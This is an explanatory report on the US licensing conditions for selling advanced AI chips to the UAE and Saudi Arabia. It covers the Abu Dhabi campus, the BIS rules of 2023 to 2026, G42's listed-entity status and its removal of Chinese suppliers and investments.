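# American conditions on Gulf access to AI chips: operators, ownership and the exclusion of Chinese suppliers

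## What the United States sells, who buys it and on what terms

American companies design the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence, and the US government decides which foreign buyers may have them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia want these chips in very large numbers. In 2023 American officials began requiring licences for such sales to both countries. They have since come to allow the sales on conditions about who supplies the rest of the equipment, who runs the data centres, who owns the companies involved and where Gulf money goes. The Emirati deal is larger and better documented than the Saudi one.

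### The AI stack and the hold on chips

An AI service rests on several layers of products, which the industry calls the stack. The bottom layer is the chips that do the arithmetic, most of them graphics processing units from the American company Nvidia. Manufacturers mount the chips in servers, and fast networks join thousands of servers so that they can work on a single job. The servers stand in a data centre, a building that mainly provides electricity and cooling. The next layer is cloud software, which a company uses to divide the processing power among customers, check who is logging in and record what they use. The models, such as those behind ChatGPT, sit above the cloud software, and the top layer is the applications that an oil company or a ministry gives its staff. The industry calls processing power compute, and measures it in chips or in megawatts of data centre power.

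One company rarely owns and runs every part of a data centre. The operator, which is the company that runs the computers day to day and decides who may use them, matters most for control over the chips. It need not own the building or the chips.

The US government wants to sell all the layers together, which leaves a country that buys the whole bundle little room for Chinese suppliers. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for "full-stack" exports, described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). Mondaq's *US Executive Order Propels American AI Exports* lists the five things a group of companies must offer together to take part: hardware with storage, cloud services and networking; data pipelines and labelling systems; models; security for those models; and applications for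 fields such as healthcare or farming.

Chips give American officials their bargaining power. Gulf states can construct their own buildings and power stations, and Chinese companies will sell them networks. But researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, visited the UAE in late 2024 and judged that China could not match the American package of chips, models and cloud services at scale. Their report, *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, describes the theory behind the policy, which is that the United States can attach conditions to the better technology because foreign governments will accept many procedural requirements to get it.

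The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, requires a licence for "advanced computing items", meaning top AI chips and the servers that contain them. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Federal Register rule that now covers the UAE, applies this requirement to exports, re-exports from another country and transfers inside the UAE. An Emirati company with permission to hold the chips therefore cannot lawfully pass them to another company that lacks it.

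The American hold over Gulf buyers lasts only as long as the American lead in chips. Chavez (2025) warned in *U.S. AI Statecraft* that China was advancing quickly in chips and that the time for striking such partnerships might be running short. The hold is also strongest before a shipment. Once the chips have arrived, the United States can mainly withhold the next batch, which matters a lot to a buyer who expects to need one.

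### What the Gulf wants and what it offers

The UAE and Saudi Arabia both want economies that can outlast oil. The UAE's national AI strategy projects that AI will add $91 billion to the economy by 2031, and officials told the CSIS researchers that they wanted it to make up 20 per cent of non-oil output by then. They also hope to sell AI services abroad. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that Peng Xiao, chief executive of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, presented them as a possible export business in October 2026. Nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, close enough for servers there to respond quickly. Saudi ambitions are, if anything, bolder. The state-backed company Humain has said that it aims to handle 7 per cent of the world's AI workloads by 2030. The motives are not only economic. One foreign official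 told the CSIS researchers that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, believes AI will soon be able to do any human job and will also revolutionise national security.

The first thing the Gulf offers in return is electricity. Projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, and a new AI campus can wait for years, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), a commentary in The National by the adviser Andrea Zanon. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named energy as the biggest challenge when he spoke in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, according to Gulf News' *ADNOC teams up with OpenAI and G42 to redefine energy innovation* (2026).

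Zanon's figures suggest that the Gulf's advantage in power is fast construction rather than abundant supply. The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, of which its data centres used about 3. One gigawatt used continuously for a year comes to 8.76 terawatt-hours. The first gigawatt of the campus that the UAE is building near Abu Dhabi would therefore need almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres used in 2025, and the planned five gigawatts would need about 44 terawatt-hours, a quarter of national consumption. Nobody keeps that much capacity idle, so the campus needs new plants. State companies are building a solar plant with batteries, which should supply one gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a one-gigawatt gas plant for data centres. If both served only the campus, they would supply two of its five gigawatts.

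The main advantage, on this account, is that state bodies plan the power stations, power lines and much of the demand together, while an American developer waits in a queue behind other applicants. However, the UAE does not yet let companies sign their own contracts for clean power, which is awkward for hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) that have made climate promises.

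The other attraction is money, since buyers of American chips are also helping to finance the American companies that will use many of them. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company created in 2024, was one of the first four equity funders of the Stargate Project, OpenAI's plan for data centres in the United States. In October 2026 OpenAI was in talks with MGX and other Emirati funds about anchoring a $30 billion financing round, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Business Times' *OpenAI’s Altman travels to UAE to sign energy, investment deals*.

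### The parties

BIS handles the rules and the paperwork, but other parts of the government also take part in decisions. When a company applies to join the UAE's list of approved entities, which may receive chips without a licence for each shipment, the secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The State Department also conducts its own diplomacy. Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs, has been the most visible American advocate of G42's security measures, and on 14 January 2026 the UAE joined the department's Pax Silica initiative, a group of partner countries that cooperate on AI, chips and critical minerals. The White House sets overall policy, and Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi project in person.

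Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, heads MGX and chairs the state AI council that helped found MGX. A promise from G42 is therefore close to a promise from the state, which makes negotiation simple. But an American official who doubts such a promise will find few independent people in Abu Dhabi to ask.

G42 is a group of companies that includes Core42, which runs cloud services, and Khazna, which builds data centres. MGX, an investment company, is not on the list of approved entities, but BIS has said that it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX.

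Humain is the Saudi counterpart. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns it, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company. Chavez compares two projects that Humain announced in May 2025. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, will operate an "AI Zone", while Humain itself will operate a set of data centres equipped with Nvidia chips.

Nvidia and its smaller competitors AMD and Cerebras want to sell chips, while American cloud and model companies want capacity, customers and, in some cases, capital. BIS has approved eight American companies to receive chips in the UAE without individual licences: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Microsoft moved first, investing $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and taking a seat on its board.

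These conditions are meant to keep out Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms networks, servers and AI chips. Huawei was in the Gulf before American suppliers had a large presence there. G42 removed Huawei equipment from its data centres to satisfy American officials, but in early 2025 Huawei was still working with e&, the UAE's state-owned telecoms company.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the UAE and US governments announced a data centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts on a site of 10 square miles (26 square kilometres). G42 would build it, and the compute would go to American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is next to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops (*UAE revises AI data center plan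 after Iranian attacks, sources say*).

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of this campus, and G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. People often use the name for the whole campus, which leads to errors in reported figures. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gives a cost of more than $30 billion for a five-gigawatt project on 19.2 square kilometres, while Reuters gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone.

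It is hard to tell how far construction of the UAE-US AI campus in Abu Dhabi has progressed. In May 2026 Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, said that the first batch of advanced chips had reached the UAE and that 200 megawatts would come online "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In August a Khazna executive said that two 100-megawatt buildings had been enclosed, that crews were installing equipment inside, and that customers would get their capacity before the end of the year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). By October the 200 megawatts were almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, though Zanon thought that month that it was unclear how far the work had come.

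Emirati officials quoted in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave a higher figure of 500 megawatts by the end of 2026, and the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives the same figure. The lower number is safer because it matches the two buildings the builder has described. As of early December 2026, no part of the campus is publicly known to be running.

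The other four gigawatts are still only planned. After Iranian attacks on the UAE during the war that began in February 2026, officials started to consider spreading the later phases over several sites, some of them underground. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

### The bargain

According to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in exchange for Nvidia chips and other American technology. The deal has six conditions.

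- Legal permission: chips go only to buyers that BIS has licensed or has listed as approved entities.
- Removal of Chinese suppliers: the buyer takes out Huawei and other Chinese equipment and sells its stakes in Chinese technology companies.
- American operators: American companies run the data centres and the cloud services.
- American ownership: G42 and Core42 become US companies by 6 April 2027, or apply again to stay on the list.
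- Monitoring: operators check who their customers are, and G42 gives American officials a view of where its chips are and who uses them.
- Investment: Emirati money goes into data centres and other projects in the United States.

These conditions are not equally binding. Legal permission and the ownership deadline are set out in a federal regulation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, promised in the May 2025 announcement that American companies would operate the data centres, but the announcement also contains the looser phrase "operated in partnership with several US companies" to describe the campus. Helberg calls G42's monitoring system "a voluntary framework".

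Whether the bargain is a good one for the United States depends on whether compute leaks to China and on who ends up dependent on whom. Compute could leak through diversion, when someone physically moves a chip to a user or country without authorisation, or through remote access, when someone elsewhere uses the chip over a network without it crossing a border. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced AI models. Those agencies would then rely on technology that American officials can restrict, while American companies would have some of their computers on Emirati soil and get some of their funding from Emirati state investors.

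### Timeline

- October 2023: BIS widens its chip controls, and exports of top AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia need a licence.
- April 2024: Microsoft announces its $1.5 billion investment in G42.
- September 2024: The US government approves advanced chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE.
- May 2025: BIS says that it will not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of limits on chip exports, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) recounts. The Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's deals with Nvidia and AWS follow in the same month.
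- November 2025: The Commerce Department authorises chip exports to G42 and Humain.
- March 2026: Iranian strikes damage two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain.
- May 2026: Al Otaiba confirms that the first batch of advanced chips has arrived in the UAE.
- July 2026: BIS gives the UAE government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies licence-free access to advanced chips in the UAE.
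- September 2026: Reuters reports that the UAE is revising its plans for the five-gigawatt campus.
- December 2026: The last month of Khazna's target for handing over the first 200 megawatts begins.

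## Choosing the legal form of access

Since 2023 American officials have drawn up four legal forms for selling advanced chips to the Gulf. They can license each shipment, approve a particular data centre, give a whole country an allowance, or put named companies on a list and let them order freely. The list, the newest form, covers G42, OpenAI and Oracle, three of the companies behind the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. The forms differ in how long a buyer waits, what it has to promise and how easily Washington can reverse its decision.

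### Licensing each shipment

Until October 2023 a company in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could buy most AI chips without a US licence. BIS had restricted sales to China a year earlier, and *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to countries from which BIS thought chips might be sent on to China. The rule covered every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that did not also belong to a group of close partners, without singling out the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Both were in D:4, the group for missile technology concerns, and JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* used the UAE as its example. Because the UAE needed chip licences as a result of being on the missile list, BIS had a drafting problem in July 2026, when it wanted to take the country off that list but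 keep the licences.

The exporter applies for the licence, naming the buyer, the goods and their intended use. BIS issues it, but the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application, according to S&P Global. Under the EAR, the agencies have 90 days to agree or refer the dispute to the president, although time officials spend waiting for more information does not count.

BIS can write almost any condition into a licence. The fullest public example is *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which BIS issued in January 2026 to set out how it will judge applications to sell certain chips to China. The law firm Pillsbury lists the terms. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each batch. Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.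 The buyer must have physical security at the site and screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access.

BIS can suspend or revoke an individual licence without notice, which stops any goods that have not yet shipped. This form of access therefore gives the US government the most control, and buyers like it least. A licence covers one set of goods, but a company putting up a 200-megawatt building wants to know that it will have servers for that building and the next. The November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain were still individual licences.

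### Approving a data centre

BIS tried to offer more certainty with *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, a rule published in October 2024. A validated end user is a foreign customer that American officials examine once and then allow to receive specified goods without a licence for each shipment. BIS already ran the programme for other kinds of buyer, and the new rule opened it to data centres in certain countries.

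A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy has 30 days after its members receive a complete application to decide whether to admit a company. Admission requires a unanimous vote, but a majority can expel a company. BIS then publishes the change as a rule. It removed some members of the wider programme in December 2024, in the same package as *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).

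There is a good case for approving sites, because most of the promises that American officials want from the Gulf are about sites: who guards the building, whose equipment is in it and who can log in. An inspector can visit and check. But officials made little use of the data centre programme in the Gulf, where the large approvals went through individual licences, and BIS abolished the programme in November 2026.

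### Giving each country an allowance

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, would have required a BIS licence to send top AI chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers by perceived risk, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes. Close allies would have faced few limits, while arms-embargoed countries would have received almost no chips. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the middle tier.

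BIS would presume in favour of licence applications for a middle-tier country until the country reached its cap, and refuse them after that, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). The cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, for the three years to the end of 2027. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the cap was equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the server and cooling, they would draw 70 megawatts, about a third of the first 200-megawatt phase in Abu Dhabi. A large operator could exceed the cap only by qualifying under an enlarged version of the data centre programme.

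A published cap treats similar countries alike. Every government can read the terms, and none has to wonder what its neighbour got for investing in an American company. The objection is that a cap insults friendly countries, and industry and several partner countries protested (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A cap also leaves Washington less to bargain with. Jenner & Block's lawyers expected that a replacement might give it leverage in trade talks with individual countries, and the Gulf deals have worked roughly that way.

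### A rule that BIS did not enforce

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department said in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The US and UAE governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus the same week.

Because a press release does not repeal a regulation, the worldwide licence requirement stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS told its staff to apply it only to exports to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and to companies with Chinese parents. This made little difference to Gulf buyers, who were in D:4 and needed a licence either way. But they no longer faced a cap, and no published rule replaced it.

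Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether Commerce could do this. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to strike the rule down through a special procedure. Commerce replied that it had only begun a process and that enforcement was at its own discretion. The two versions of its press release did not help its position, since one said Commerce had "announced" a rescission and the other said it had "initiated" one.

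In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), GAO found that the planned repeal of the Diffusion Rule was not final, so there was nothing yet to review. It found that the decision not to enforce the rule was final, and that this decision itself counted as a rule because it applied to everyone and changed what exporters had to do. GAO contrasted it with a case in which the Education Department had eased penalties on missed student loan payments for a year. Those borrowers still owed the money, whereas Commerce had set aside the whole Diffusion Rule, including the licences, the reporting and the exceptions that would have helped some exporters.

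Commerce had therefore skipped a legal step. Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule remained in force and that nobody had validly excused exporters from it. GAO cannot fine an agency or order it to act, and BIS carried on as before. BIS had sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, under the heading of a planned partial repeal, but withdrew it on 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). Morgan Lewis reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule.

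One administration wrote a detailed system of limits, and the next set it aside with a press release. A future administration could end a generous Gulf deal the same way, and a buyer in Abu Dhabi would have little recourse.

### The July 2026 rule, clause by clause

BIS made its present arrangement with the UAE in a rule that took effect on its release, 10 July 2026. There was no public comment period, because export control law exempts such rules from one. BIS justified the change by the UAE's military cooperation, including its help in the war against Iran, and Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, pointed to the revenue it could bring American technology companies. Licence-free access to sensitive goods depends on BIS approving the recipient by name, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026)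 explains, so some press reports were wrong to describe these goods as licence-free for the whole country.

BIS began by removing the UAE from group D:3, for chemical and biological weapons concerns, and from D:4. The effects are mostly military. Before this, for example, an exporter could not use the standard exception for temporary exports to show a drone controlled for missile-technology reasons at an Emirati trade fair. Drones still need authorisation, but exporters can use more exceptions. Steptoe (2026) adds that the State Department, which licenses weapons under separate regulations, had made no matching change.

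BIS then put the UAE in group A:5, which holds the closest partners. Members can normally use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which allows many sensitive goods to be shipped without individual licences if the parties exchange certain assurances and keep records. For the UAE, BIS added a footnote that limits STA to approved entities, so most companies there do not get the main benefit of A:5 membership.

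These two changes moved the UAE out of country group D:4, which had triggered the chip licence requirement in 2023, and into a group that BIS exempts. On their own they would have ended the requirement, so BIS restored it. Baker McKenzie noted that it did so in two ways. For less powerful AI chips, BIS amended the regulation itself. For the most powerful ones, it only said in the rule's preamble, or explanatory introduction, that it would keep enforcing the requirement in the UAE. From July to November 2026, the control on the most powerful chips therefore depended on a statement that BIS would enforce a Diffusion Rule provision it was otherwise mostly ignoring.

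The exemption is for the approved entities listed in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. A shipment qualifies only if the "ultimate consignee", meaning the final recipient, and every end user are on the list. The purchaser and any middlemen need not be on it, so another company could pay for servers that G42 receives and uses.

| Who in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under STA | End date |
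|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| Any other company, including MGX | No | No | Not applicable |

The government class excludes state-owned corporations and the contractors and grantees of government agencies, which in the UAE leaves out a large part of what most people would call the state. The approval for the American companies covers all their subsidiaries. For G42, BIS named particular companies, and Khazna, the G42 company that builds the data centres, is not among them. STA is useful to the American companies because they can use it to bring in security equipment for their sites, such as thermal imaging cameras.

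BIS's promise of favourable review for MGX appears only in the preamble and does not authorise anything by itself, as Morgan Lewis points out, so somebody still has to apply each time.

Other companies can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. The commerce secretary's decision, due within 30 days, can cover chips, STA or both. BIS then has five days to tell the applicant and begin adding it to the list, but no deadline for finishing. The Defense and Energy departments have no formal role, although both review ordinary licences. BIS says little about the standard for approval beyond mentioning American security and foreign policy interests and an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record".

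The approvals for G42 and Core42 end on 6 April 2027, 270 days after 10 July. The published text gives 6 April in both places where the date appears, but some lawyers' notes give a different date. For example, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 April.

The preamble and the regulation do not quite match. Under the preamble, the two firms must apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline, a phrase that BIS does not define. The regulation omits that phrase, and the approvals expire on 6 April "absent subsequent notice by BIS". On a strict reading, G42 could become an American company in March and still lose its approval if BIS published nothing. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found export control specialists who had never seen a clause like it and did not know whether to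 take it seriously.

BIS also warned that being on the list does not override Part 744 of the EAR, which requires licences for particular dangerous uses and users. For example, a listed company still cannot receive chips for a barred military project. The warning looked routine in July but became much more important in November.

### What the July text leaves out

The July rule does not specify who must operate a data centre, list barred Chinese suppliers, set a technical security standard or limit the number of chips. It therefore does not settle whether G42 may install a Huawei switch next to its Nvidia servers.

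Officials cite those conditions when they defend the deal, but the conditions come from the 2025 agreement between the two governments, the terms of earlier licences, and undertakings by G42 that an American official has called voluntary. Morgan Lewis notes that certain Emirati companies built their security frameworks to satisfy earlier authorisations, and expects those frameworks to shape what officials ask of others. But a new shipment that relies on the list does not need a licence, so officials cannot write the conditions into one. The only standing check that BIS describes is its export control officer in the UAE, who works with the local authorities.

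BIS has therefore published stricter terms for selling certain chips to China than for selling the most powerful ones to the UAE. Private undertakings may fill the gap. Officials might prefer them because they can be changed quickly and without embarrassing an ally, but breaking one is not necessarily illegal. If G42 let a Chinese contractor into a server hall, BIS might have no violation of the July rule to punish, and the public might first learn of the problem when a renewal was not granted. Other Emirati companies also have to guess what they must do to qualify.

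### What BIS changed in November 2026

BIS then published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 19 November 2026. This interim final rule took effect immediately, and BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. The rule uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term.

The rule finally repeals the Diffusion Rule, with its tiers and caps. It also abolishes the data centre version of the validated end user programme, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out. The UAE's options are now the individual licence and the list.

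BIS kept the list and moved the licence requirement for the most powerful chips from a preamble into the regulation. It also softened the requirement. Unlisted Emirati buyers must still apply for a licence, but Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS will review applications for the UAE with a presumption of approval.

The new control that applies to everybody, listed or not, covers Chinese customers who use chips over a network. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS placed this control in Part 744, so the July exemption does not cover it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found no exception for data centres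 that American companies run.

BIS may not have the power to do all this. Since 2009 it had advised that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. WilmerHale adds that BIS had been asking Congress for a law on the subject and that Congress has not passed one. A court might therefore narrow the control.

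The rule also makes it less clear who decides. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the Commerce Department signed it. Emirati officials who had concentrated on Commerce would therefore not have been talking to the people who wrote the rule.

### One order, four buyers

Suppose a manufacturer receives an order in December 2026 for 100 servers, each with eight H100 chips, for delivery to the UAE. The 800 chips total about 12.7 million TPP.

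If Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary places the order and will use the servers itself, nobody applies for a licence. The manufacturer checks that the recipient and all end users are on the list, keeps its records and ships. Since November, it must also find out how Microsoft screens its cloud customers, because BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use if a data centre abroad will not supply that information.

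G42 can order on nearly the same terms, without the STA privileges. The exemption must apply when the servers ship, so if G42 orders in December and they leave the factory in May 2027, the manufacturer will need a licence unless BIS has extended the approval. This gives G42 a reason to take delivery early. If G42 then hands 20 of the servers to an unlisted Emirati company, that is a transfer within the country and needs a separate licence.

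An unlisted Emirati firm can get access to AI chips in three ways. The approval for government agencies does not cover e&, the state-owned telecoms company, for example, but the manufacturer can apply for a licence to supply it, with a presumption of approval. e& can also ask to join the list, which takes about five weeks plus the time BIS needs to publish the addition. Or it can rent time on servers belonging to Microsoft or G42, in which case no chip changes hands and e& probably needs no permission. Many firms will surely find renting easiest. The list therefore turns unlisted companies into customers of listed ones, a commercial effect that BIS does not mention.

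If the buyer were the Dubai subsidiary of a Chinese company, its Emirati address would not help, because a separate licence requirement depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces this requirement to November 2023, and BIS restated it in May 2026 after the non-enforcement of the Diffusion Rule confused exporters. If the subsidiary instead rented all 100 servers from G42, it would exceed the 12 million TPP threshold, and G42 would need a licence to provide them. Renting 90 servers, about 11.4 million TPP, would keep it under the threshold, although BIS interprets an older control as covering Chinese companies that use more than half of a data centre's computing power.

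### Speed, leverage and reversibility

Once a company is on the list, this is the fastest form of access. BIS expects the July rule to save about 50 licence applications a year but values the saved paperwork at only $950, so paperwork was evidently not the burden. The buyer gains a predictable delivery date, which lets it plan a building. The presumption of approval narrows the gap for companies not on the list, though a purchase that will probably get a licence is still harder to finance than one that doesn't need a licence.

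Individual licences give the United States more leverage because buyers must apply again for each new batch, and officials can ask for something new each time. They also involve the Defense Department, whose concerns may differ from those of the Commerce Department. With a list of approved companies, most of the bargaining happens before a company joins. After that, officials have to threaten expulsion, which is a severe penalty for a small breach. Country caps put pressure on governments but gave individual companies little reason to improve, because careful and careless companies in the same country drew on the same allowance.

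No legal form of access allows chips to be recovered once they have arrived. The November control comes closest. WilmerHale explains that BIS now requires a licence if a data centre that already has its chips starts selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, because it counts the change of use as a transfer.

BIS can act on future shipments very quickly, because it can amend the list by publishing a rule on any day it chooses, with no comment period. Removing G42 would publicly insult the Emirati government, but officials can act more quietly by sending a particular company an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that it needs a licence for particular goods. S&P Global quotes Kessler as saying that such letters do not "necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as a licence. The November rule allows BIS to send them about data centres that might serve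 Chinese customers. Because that power is in Part 744, a letter to Nvidia could hold up deliveries to a listed company without removing that company from the list.

The expiry date is the other way to avoid a confrontation, because the approvals of G42 and Core42 will end if American officials do nothing. For the United States this is better than a permanent listing, but the November rule has weakened it. If the approvals lapse, the two companies will need individual licences, and BIS now presumes approval for the UAE. They would no longer be free to order without asking, and the Defense and Energy departments would regain a formal say. But they would probably still get their chips, unless BIS also withdrew the presumption.

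## Excluding Chinese suppliers and investors

The July 2026 rule names no barred suppliers, so G42's exclusion of Chinese companies depends mainly on promises it made in 2023 and 2024, while American officials were deciding whether to trust it with chips. G42 seems to have kept its promise to remove Huawei equipment from its data centres. Its claim to have given up its Chinese investments is more doubtful, because a company with the same royal owner took over the fund that held some of them.

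### What an exclusion can cover

The usual reason for excluding a supplier is the risk of hidden access. A server contains a small management computer that administrators use to restart or update the machine remotely, and the manufacturer normally supplies its software. A manufacturer under pressure from its government could use that software to read data or shut machines down. Network equipment carries a somewhat different risk. Someone who controls a router cannot read data that was encrypted before it left the building, but can see who is communicating with whom and can cut the connection.

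Technology transfer depends more on people. An engineer who comes to repair a storage cabinet may learn how the Nvidia cluster beside it works, and a Chinese research partner may get to use the cluster. Beijing can also influence a Gulf company that has Chinese assets by threatening those assets.

| Object | Main risk | Published terms that bear on the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Huawei gains customers and replaces American suppliers | BIS guidance of May 2025, which applies worldwide |
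| Servers and storage | Hidden access | G42's promise to phase out Huawei hardware |
| Network equipment | Hidden access, interruption | G42's promise, for its own data centres |
| Cloud services | Access to customers' data | G42's move to Microsoft's cloud |
| Models | Hidden behaviour, slanted answers | None |
| Staff | Technology transfer | G42's own screening |
| Customers | Chinese companies use American chips | Customer checks agreed by Microsoft and G42; BIS's November 2026 rule |
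| Shareholdings | Influence, technology transfer | G42's statement that it has sold its Chinese investments |

AI models are the hardest Chinese products to exclude, because several Chinese companies publish open models that anyone can download and run on American chips without further contact with the developer. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) describes these models as a challenge that an American strategy built around chips may struggle to counter.

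### Writing the clause

A drafter has to decide which companies count as Chinese. Naming them is clearest, but a named company can sell through a new subsidiary. G42 used an official list instead. In Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024), Microsoft and G42 said that G42 and its affiliates do not do business with anyone on the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several American departments' lists of restricted foreign companies and people.

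Anyone can search the list, and American officials can update it without a new negotiation. But it includes only parties they have decided to restrict, and many Chinese companies are not on it. G42 could comply fully with the policy and still buy servers from an unlisted Chinese manufacturer.

A vendor exclusion could instead use the broader test that BIS applies to chip exports, which depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. This test would cover unlisted companies and their foreign subsidiaries, but not a Chinese component inside an American server or a Chinese investor with a minority stake.

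It is also unclear which companies G42's policy binds, because Microsoft did not define "affiliates." In commercial contracts, the term often includes every company under the same controlling owner. Under that definition, the policy would bind a large part of Abu Dhabi's economy, since Sheikh Tahnoon's private investment firm, Royal Group, owns G42 and many other businesses.

Equipment already in use needs a separate term because a ban on new purchases leaves it in place, and it may still need repairs and software updates from the supplier. A removal deadline deals with this, but the buyer must first move its customers' work elsewhere. G42 began moving its older public cloud to Microsoft's Azure in November 2023 and was still moving it in September 2024.

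### G42's break with China

G42, founded in 2018, built its early business partly with Chinese companies. According to Confino's *'We cannot work with both sides'* (2023), Huawei supplied servers and other data centre equipment, and G42 had ties to the genetics company BGI Genomics. It also owned about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In 2022 G42 launched 42XFund, a $10 billion technology fund headquartered in Shanghai. A former head of strategic investments at the Chinese retailer JD.com ran the Shanghai office, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42's China-focused fund is now run by Lunate*.

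On 27 November 2023 The New York Times reported that the Biden administration had been pressing G42 to cut its ties to China. American officials had warned the company and Emirati intelligence that China might be using those ties for espionage. They also feared that China could use G42 to obtain advanced AI technology and Americans' genetic data, which donated COVID tests might have collected. The CIA had written a classified report on Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, who had given up American citizenship to become an Emirati.

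Xiao appeared at a conference in Abu Dhabi two days later. Gordon (2023), in *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*, quotes him as saying that he had not "finished reading" the article. Another G42 executive, Talal Al Kaissi, told The New York Times that G42 was working with Microsoft to replace a "legacy technology supplier" whose products included Chinese hardware.

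In December Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he said. Al-Monitor noted that the aim was to keep access to American chips. Xiao added that the Chinese companies were not leaders in AI.

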